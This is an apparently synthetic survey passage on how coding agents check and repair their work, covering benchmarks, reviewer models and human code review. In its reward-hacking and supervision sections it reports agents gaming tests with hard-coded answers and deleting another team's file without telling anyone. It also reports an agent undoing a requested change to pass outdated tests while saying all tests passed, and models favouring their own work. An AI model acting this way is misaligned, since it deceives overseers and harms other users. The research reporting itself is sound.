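Xinyun Chen and colleagues introduced an early version of the loop, Self-Debug, in 2023. The model explained its own program and used the results of running it to find the fault. In 2024, Olausson and colleagues asked in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* whether repairing programs worked better than using the same amount of computation to generate new ones. For models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the gains from repair were often modest and sometimes absent. They grew when a stronger model or a person explained the failure, which suggests that those models had more trouble diagnosing a fault than correcting it.

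More recent work trains a system to decide how to respond to an error message. *Toward Executable Multi-framework Front-end Code Generation with Self-Correction* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents MESCoder, which turns a screenshot of a web page into a project for React, Vue or Angular, three popular toolkits for building websites. Such a project has several files that must work together before anything appears on screen.

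MESCoder first divides the page into a tree of regions. A language model writes the code for one region at a time. A sandbox builds and runs the partial project and returns a summary of the errors. A small neural network, the controller, then chooses whether to continue, repair one spot, repair a group of related files, join finished parts, or stop. Training updates only the controller and leaves the language model's weights fixed.

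On 200 test pages, MESCoder raised the share of Angular projects that built and ran from 71.1% to 89.2% with GPT-4o, and from 68.7% to 87.1% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains were much smaller where one attempt usually worked. With GPT-4o, the share rose from 97.3% to 99.1% for React and from 94.9% to 97.8% for Vue.

The gains depended on how the controller used the errors. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4o's projects that built and ran, by page difficulty.

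| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no repair | 95.1 | 87.4 | 77.8 |
| Repair by fixed rules | 96.3 | 90.1 | 80.3 |
| MESCoder, controller trained only on prepared examples | 96.6 | 81.6 | 70.0 |
| MESCoder, controller also trained by trial and error | 98.6 | 95.3 | 91.7 |

On medium and hard pages, the half-trained controller did worse than no repair at all. It kept treating faults that spanned several files as local until it ran out of steps. Li and colleagues also tested a set of cases in which local repairs had stopped reducing the number of errors. Always repairing locally rescued 21.7% of these cases. Always repairing a whole group of files rescued 44.8%, and didn't rescue more because the broad edits also disturbed files that had been working. The fully trained controller, which chose between the two, rescued 76.2%.

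The improvement can't be credited to error messages alone, because the division into regions also contributed. Without that division, the average success rate fell from 95.4% to 80.8%, below the roughly 88% that GPT-4o achieved in one attempt.

These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably need less help to produce a project that builds. The test also measures only whether the project compiles and runs, so a page with the cards in the wrong order would pass.

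### Repairing a page from its picture

Layout errors rarely produce an error message, so one way to detect them is to render the page and show the model a screenshot. *ComUICoder* (Xiao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of self-revision on 150 complex pages from 40 websites and found that it worsened most measures of layout. Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked to reproduce each page from a picture, scored 0.852 on block match, which measures how much of the page's area has a counterpart in the original. When prompted to revise its own work, it scored 0.751. The positions and text also got worse, although the colours improved.

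Xiao and colleagues argue that two whole-page pictures don't show a model which element is wrong or what to change. Their system compares the pages element by element. It matches text by wording, and icons and images by position, size and appearance. Ordinary software then turns each difference into an instruction, such as moving a title 20 pixels right or adding a missing button. The system starts with the blocks that are large and badly wrong.

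This feedback raised block match from 0.748 to 0.792 in a basic version of the system, but only from 0.885 to 0.898 in the full version. Dividing the page sensibly before writing any code improved the score more than the repairs did.

The method also needs a picture of the correct page, which a developer designing something new doesn't have. *Editable Visual Design* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop for posters and infographics that works without one. The agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, writes the page, and a browser runs fixed checks for problems such as elements that overflow their bounds or images that fail to load. A model then judges balance, alignment and legibility from a screenshot, and the agent fixes any problems found, usually in one or two rounds.

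In one example from Ye and colleagues, a field guide with 120 separate layers, the review found real layout defects and the agent repaired them. A travel poster with six layers passed without changes. They report such cases but no scores, because there is no correct answer for what a poster should look like. Their pages have a fixed size in pixels, so the review doesn't test whether a layout adapts to a phone.

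XCompat detects pages that fail to adapt to other screens. Guo and colleagues found that 68% of generated pages broke on some device or browser, and they built XCompat from the faults they had catalogued. It compares a page in Chrome on Windows with the same page on another device or browser, using screenshots and the page structure, which is the browser's record of every element with its position and size. It uses fixed rules to check for a missing viewport setting, content wider than the screen, new overlaps, stretched images and elements that have disappeared.

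The researchers tested XCompat on 408 pairs of renderings from pages they had not used to design it. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were justified, was 0.917. Its recall, the share of the faults that it found, was 0.889. The usual combined score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which gives 0.903. The reported rates imply that 99 of the pairs had a fault and 309 did not, so the results for all the detectors can also be given as counts.

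| Detector | Faults found, out of 99 | False alarms, out of 309 |
|---|---|---|
| XCompat | 88 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5, page structure only | 80 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5, page structure and screenshots | 88 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, page structure only | 80 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, page structure and screenshots | 67 | 18 |
| ReDeCheck, an older tool for testing layouts | 65 | 125 |

With screenshots, GPT-5.5 found eight more faults but raised 30 more false alarms, while Opus 4.8 found fewer faults and raised more false alarms. Guo and colleagues suggest that full-page pictures contain many harmless differences that distract a model from clearer evidence, such as an element's coordinates. This fits the results from Dan's coloured blocks, where models reasoned almost perfectly from coordinates and much less well from pictures.

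In the simple model, XCompat has a d of about 0.89 and an f of about 0.03. Each comparison takes about an eighth of a second. XCompat doesn't repair anything, so r depends on the assistant that receives its output. The test pages came from the same eight tools as the pages its rules were based on, and pages from other tools may break in ways the rules don't cover. In five of its 11 misses, content ran past the edge of the screen by too little to trigger the rule.

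### What a proof covers

Tests and renderings check only a few runs of a program, whereas a proof can cover all the runs of a certain kind. Until recently, such proofs took years of expert work. Language models suit the task because the check is so strict. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal proof into mainstream programming. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified, so it is very unlikely to accept a false proof.

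Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest effort of this kind so far. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of semi-random inputs to try to make it crash. Software turned each test into a formal statement, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash, whereas a fuzz test tries only a tiny fraction of those inputs, however long it runs.

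The proofs total about 180 million lines for Rocq, the same checker that Claude Opus 5.5 used to prove race conditions. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Nobody has to read the proofs, as long as the checker is sound and the statement at the top means what people think it does. OpenNET reports that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. If some input crashes a program, no valid proof exists, so a failed attempt can lead to the bug.

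EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs apply to 239 entry points into the 123 libraries, and to a mathematical model of a Linux system on a RISC-V processor. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (checks that the programmers had written into the code), but not every kind of bug. A function that no fuzz test reaches may still crash, and so may a library compiled for a different processor. The test programs are also single-threaded, so the proofs don't address race conditions.

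A program can exit normally with the wrong answer, which matters most for the errors in this report's earlier examples. Billing code that wrongly charges a customer on the 28th would still satisfy a theorem that the code never crashes. To rule out that error, the theorem has to specify the right date.

OpenNET reports that Claude proved that zlib, the compression code in the Linux kernel, conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for its format. Most business software has no such standard, so someone would first have to write the rules down. If they got a rule wrong, the proof would show only that the software follows the wrong rule.

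### Passing the check without doing the task

An agent can respond to a failed check by changing its work so that the check passes but the error remains, which is known as reward hacking. In the billing example, it could add a line that returns the expected date for the exact inputs in the tests and leave the calculation unchanged. The simple model doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the agent will try to fix the error.

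The rules for accepting work may encourage this. Vaid (2026) tested six frontier models in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, telling agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, before agents could see any teammate's submission, 33% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents cheated, so catching cheats did not solve the problem. In a shared project, agents can therefore learn how to cheat from a log of other agents' rejected attempts.

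Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan runs agents through 25 scenarios and publishes the average share of runs in which they cheat. In early December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates from the same test of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

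The gap between 1% and 50% is too large to be caused by the test's design. Small differences mean less, because a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't judge how closely they resemble everyday work.

Hidden tests with different inputs would expose the billing agent's special case, but they don't catch every kind of cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it. A test that measures only free space would pass. To detect the damage, the test would also have to check that the files in use were still there.

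## Supervision by people and by other models

The agent that deleted another team's file passed its test because the test measured only free space. Anyone on the other team would have noticed the loss at once. A supervisor can check the result against what the user wanted and look at it where people use it, and an agent's own tests often do neither.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) examined 55,487 requests that ten coding agents had submitted as finished. The agents had run tests before 97% of these submissions. Hidden tests rejected 8.6% of all submissions and 8.3% of those that followed a passing test run, so a passing run was almost no evidence that the work was right.

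One of their cases concerns lkml, a small Python library. An early request was for output with no colon after a name, but two old tests still required one. When Claude Fable 5 had to add a function for lists two requests later, it noticed the two failing tests, put the colon back and reported that all 87 tests passed. The person who had asked for the colon to be removed would have spotted the mistake immediately.

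### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta at Amazon built BOBA-Bench to measure what happens when nobody catches such mistakes. They turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests, with each request based on a change the project's developers had made. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the instructions from the tests the developers had added, and models from three families checked the instructions against those tests.

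The agent receives one request at a time, each in a new conversation, and works on the code as it stood after the previous request. After each request, a separate program runs the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones. The agent never receives the results, and the next request arrives whether or not the tests pass.

When a request started from code that had passed all its tests, the agents completed it about 95% of the time. All the hidden tests passed at the end of the chain in 51% of attempts, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. The agent got through all 20 requests without missing one or breaking an earlier test in only 39% of attempts.

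Most of that drop is simple compounding. An agent that succeeds at each request with probability 0.95, independently of the others, gets through 20 of them with probability

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36,

which is close to the measured 39%. The rate of first failures stayed roughly constant along the chains, at about 2.8% per request for Opus 5.5 and 6% for Opus 4.8. This small difference left Opus 5.5 with 56% of its chains free of failures and Opus 4.8 with 28%. The contrast between 95% and 51% therefore doesn't show by itself that one mistake causes others, since 20 independent chances to fail would produce a similar drop.

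The most common first failure was a regression, usually in something the agent itself had added earlier. In the command-line library cleo, request 8 asked for three decorators, two of which also had to work alone. Decorators are labels that a programmer writes above a function, and these registered the function as a command. Request 9 asked for a way to stack all three on one function. GPT-5.6 searched the project's history for behaviour it should preserve, saw that the latest commit had added the decorators, and concluded that there was nothing to protect. In its new version, the two decorators no longer worked alone. Its tests passed, and the fault remained at the end of the chain. Four other models broke the same two tests.

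### Checked and unchecked code

Cuadron and Gupta tested whether correct code is harder to build on when an agent wrote it. They gave eleven models the same next request, starting either from the developers' code or from the agent's code, which had passed hidden tests. Success was on average only 1 point lower on the agent's code, and the largest drop for any model was 3.6 points.

Unnoticed mistakes made a much larger difference. For five models, the next request failed 18 percentage points more often after an unnoticed mistake than after verified work, not counting failures that were already there. But difficult requests tend to occur close together in a project, so the requests that follow a mistake may be harder. Cuadron and Gupta therefore tried the same requests on the developers' correct code with three of the models.

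| Model | Failure rate after a silent miss | Failure rate on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 5.6% |

Some of the 18 points came from harder requests, and the remaining difference for Fable could be due to chance. For the other two models, the mistake itself at least doubled the failure rate. Such mistakes also tend to last. Of the 12,401 tests that failed at some point during a chain, only 27% passed again, mostly within one or two requests.

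### One message from outside

In another experiment, when the agent failed any request except the last in a chain, it got one chance to fix its work before the next request arrived. It received the original instructions again, with a message that external verification had failed but no hint of what was wrong. The table compares one attempt at each chain with and without these messages.

| Model | All tests pass at the end, no messages | All tests pass at the end, with messages | Chains with a regression, no messages | Chains with a regression, with messages |
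|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% | 73.9% | 21.1% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7% | 69.6% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.8% | 63.9% | 42.1% | 46.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 67.1% | 31.1% | 34.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.1% | 53.9% | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 48.9% | 52.9% | 37.1% | 45.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46.4% | 68.6% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.7% | 46.8% | 43.2% | 47.9% |
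| Kimi K3 | 45.4% | 52.5% | 44.3% | 47.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% | 44.6% | 41.1% | 50.0% |

On average, the messages raised completion from 51% to 59%, though the gains for the three GPT models were small enough to be due to chance. Regressions became more common for all ten models, rising on average from 35% of chains to 41%. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to the agent starting each repair without the conversation in which it wrote the code, so that it has to work out again how the parts fit together.

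Agents fixed a much larger share of detected errors when the supervisor's message was more specific. When told which tests had failed, Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of the faulty states in one round, compared with 16.8% when told only that something was wrong. Four rounds of the vague message raised the lower figure to only 28.8%. For GPT-6.1 Sol, naming the tests raised the rate from 12.6% to 37.1%. Repairs made after the tests were named also changed more code, and about 12% of them broke something else.

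A real supervisor will sometimes object to correct work. To measure the effect, Cuadron and Gupta added false alarms on 100 chains, this time keeping each chain in one conversation. GPT-6 Astra completed 49 chains without a supervisor, 64 with a perfect one, 64 when the supervisor wrongly rejected a tenth of the correct work, and 53 when it rejected half. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 44, 60, 58 and 47 under the same conditions. When a false alarm led the agents to make a needless repair, the code still worked afterward about 98% of the time.

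False alarms did more damage when each repair began in a fresh conversation. Opus 5.5 completed 69 chains alone and 76 with a perfect supervisor, but 71 when the supervisor wrongly flagged a tenth of correct work and 67 when it flagged half. Occasional false alarms are therefore tolerable, but a supervisor who objects to everything may be no better than none.

BOBA-Bench's limits affect all these figures. It covers only Python, and many of the projects are small, with a median of 424 lines of code at the start of the first chain. Code can also pass fixed tests without doing what a user wants, and no person has reviewed the instructions. A model re-examined the doubtful cases among 4,787 failed requests and attributed 795 of the failures, about one in six, to tests that went beyond the instructions or conflicted with them. Another model or attempt had passed nearly all the doubtful requests,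 so they were at least possible. The agents' true completion rate is probably somewhat higher than 51%.

### Models as reviewers

If a second model could reliably recognise wrong work, it could send the message itself. Cuadron and Gupta tested this with 1,090 wrong implementations, 109 from each of the ten models. They paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Every model then reviewed all 2,180 without knowing which model had written them, and could write and run tests. The verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

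| Reviewer | Wrong code it accepted | Correct code it rejected | Pairs it judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 42% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 4% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 2% | 5% |

The reviewers differed mainly in how strict they were. Astra caught far more wrong code than Opus 4.8, but it was about as likely to reject correct code as wrong code. The three GPT models were also biased towards their own work, accepting 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations and 37% to 52% of other models'.

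The reviewers' tests seldom helped. Nearly every review included running the code, but only 2% to 13% of the test sets, depending on the reviewer, failed on the wrong version and passed on the correct one. A reviewer that misreads the request will test for the wrong thing, just as the original agent did. Some of the errors may also have been impossible to recognise from one request. For example, cleo's request 9 doesn't mention a decorator used alone, so a reviewer would have had to know about request 8.

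Other experiments suggest that model reviewers do better when they know the rule. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of several short Python functions. Some bugs were textbook errors, such as a wrong leap-year rule. Others broke an industry convention. For example, one function calculated an insurance premium using a fixed 365-day year when it should have used the actual number of days in the period. Across four models, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how clearly the code revealed the convention. With only five functions in each set, the range is weak evidence of how often reviewers succeed, but it fits the billing example, where a reviewer can't object to a charge on 28 March without knowing that the customer should pay on the last day of the month.

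*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often rejected correct code even when they had a precise description of the task, and that more elaborate prompts could make this worse. Several reviewers may catch more defects than one. In *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), one review session covered 57% of the known defects and a panel of three covered 84%. But the test used only five of the project's own files, and coverage doesn't account for false alarms.

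A correct example to compare against also helps. GPT-5.5 did well in the earlier layout tests, where it could compare each page with a rendering that worked. It only had to find a harmful difference, a much narrower task than deciding whether a program does what somebody wanted.

### What developers keep

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions between developers and coding agents, along with the code the developers finally saved to their projects. In the September 2026 version of the dataset, 59.4% of the lines agents wrote ended up in the saved code, compared with 44.3% in the first version, from April.

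The survival rate divides the agent's surviving lines by every line it wrote, drafts included, so the remainder is not an error rate. Suppose an agent writes 60 lines, replaces 40 of them after the developer asks for a different design, and the developer saves all 60 lines of the result. The agent has written 100 lines, so the survival rate is 60%, even if none of them contained a bug. Developers also delete working code when they change their minds. Faulty code can also survive in full, for example if it charges a customer on the wrong day and nobody notices.

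The dataset leaves out sessions whose output the developer abandoned entirely, which biases the figure upwards. The rise since April isn't a clean measure of progress either, because the number of projects more than tripled between the two versions and the share of sessions that used Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%.

Developers sometimes keep more of an agent's code when they check it less. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code. Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in those sessions, compared with 55.9% when they wrote some of the code themselves. But an automatic security checker found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in the code written almost entirely by agents, compared with 0.15 in the jointly written code. The projects may have differed in other ways, so a lack of checking may not explain the whole gap.

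Developers supervised actively in most respects. In the Claude Code sessions, they objected to the result or reported a failure after about 46% of their prompts, while the agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns. Tang and colleagues, who drew some of their sessions from an earlier version of the same dataset, found that most visible fixes came only after the user had corrected the agent. Baumann and colleagues describe one session in which an agent kept adjusting the wrong setting of an animation despite the user's corrections. In another, the agent said it had fixed a feature, and the user replied with a screenshot showing it was still broken.

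### How people review pull requests

In many projects, new code arrives as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone can review before it becomes part of the project. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 pull requests from AI agents on GitHub and found that 61% received no review. This seems to depend more on the project than on who wrote the code. In projects where the researchers also had human-written pull requests, review was much more common, and people reviewed both kinds about equally often.

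| What happened to the pull request | Agent-written (9,616) | Human-written (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviewed it | 29% | 35% |
| Only AI tools reviewed it | 41% | 35% |
| At least one person reviewed it | 30% | 31% |

The content of those reviews differed more. Instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, made up 26% of human comments on the agents' pull requests but under 2% on human-written ones. Excluding these instructions and messages to other automated tools, people left about 0.6 comments per reviewed pull request from an agent and 1.1 per reviewed pull request from a person. These counts still include remarks like "thanks", so they overstate how much careful checking took place.

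Reviewers also seem to become more lenient with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. Between their earliest and latest reviews, their approval rate rose by 14.5 points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%, while pull requests waited about 3.5 times as long for a review. The size of the pull requests hardly changed, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell meanwhile. The study attributes the pattern to habit and a growing workload, but reviewers could also have learned, correctly, which agents' work they could trust. Telling these explanations apart would require counting the errors in the code reviewers approved.

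Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In a survey of 239 practitioners (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026, *Plausible Is Not Enough*), 61% said they require more evidence for AI-written pull requests. If doubts remained, 44% said they would block an AI-written pull request, compared with 19% for a human-written one. For AI-written code, 55% considered their own reasoning through critical cases sufficient evidence for approval, compared with 29% for human-written code. The questions about the two kinds of code appeared side by side, with the human version always first, which may have encouraged people to report a difference. The answers are also self-reported and may not match how people review code when they are busy.

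AI-written code can add to that workload. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-written code than human-written code. Garousi (2026), in *Human Oversight and Overload*, describes constant checking and an overwhelming number of suggestions as two hidden burdens of AI tools, based on practitioners' opinions rather than measurements.

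There is less evidence on how many errors reviewers catch. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions to code. Telling them that an AI had written a revision made no clear difference, but making the code more complex led them to accept more of the incorrect revisions. That is a reason to ask an agent for several small changes instead of one large one. The experiment doesn't show what share of errors reviewers catch in ordinary work with current models, and neither do the GitHub records, because nobody ran hidden tests on the approved code.

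### Checks worth a person's time

A person can't check everything an agent produces, and much of it doesn't need checking. A check is most valuable just before the agent builds on a piece of work. At a failure rate of 5% per request, the chance of at least one mistake passes 50% at request 14, and by then other code may depend on the mistake.

For layout, software can open a page at many screen sizes and report anything that overlaps or runs off the edge. A person's time is better spent using the page on a phone, with real names and prices, and judging whether it serves its purpose. If something looks wrong, a screenshot with a sentence such as "the second card is cut off" gives the agent much more information than "still broken". The large gains from naming the failing tests suggest that such a description is worth writing.

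A program can do the counting for dates and deadlines, but a person has to supply the rule. It takes a few minutes to choose awkward test cases, such as 31 January, the days on either side of a deadline and the night when the clocks change. The person should write down the right answers before looking at the program's.

Running the program to test parallel threads is a poor use of time, because faults as rare as the one in the Saturn library almost never show up that way. A person can leave a model checker to explore the possible orders in which the threads' steps run. The person can then decide which data the threads must share and what must always be true of it, and confirm that the code shares that data.

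When state builds up over many changes, people most easily skip checking that earlier features still work. In the cleo case, trying one decorator by itself would have taken a minute. Saving each check as a test in the project is better still, because later agents can run it. When Cuadron and Gupta left the tests for earlier requests visible to the agents, the success rates of GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 on the next request were 4 to 5 points higher. Some of that gain came from names and conventions that the tests revealed. Saved tests also need updating when the rules change, or an agent may restore the old behaviour to make an outdated test pass, as Fable did in lkml.
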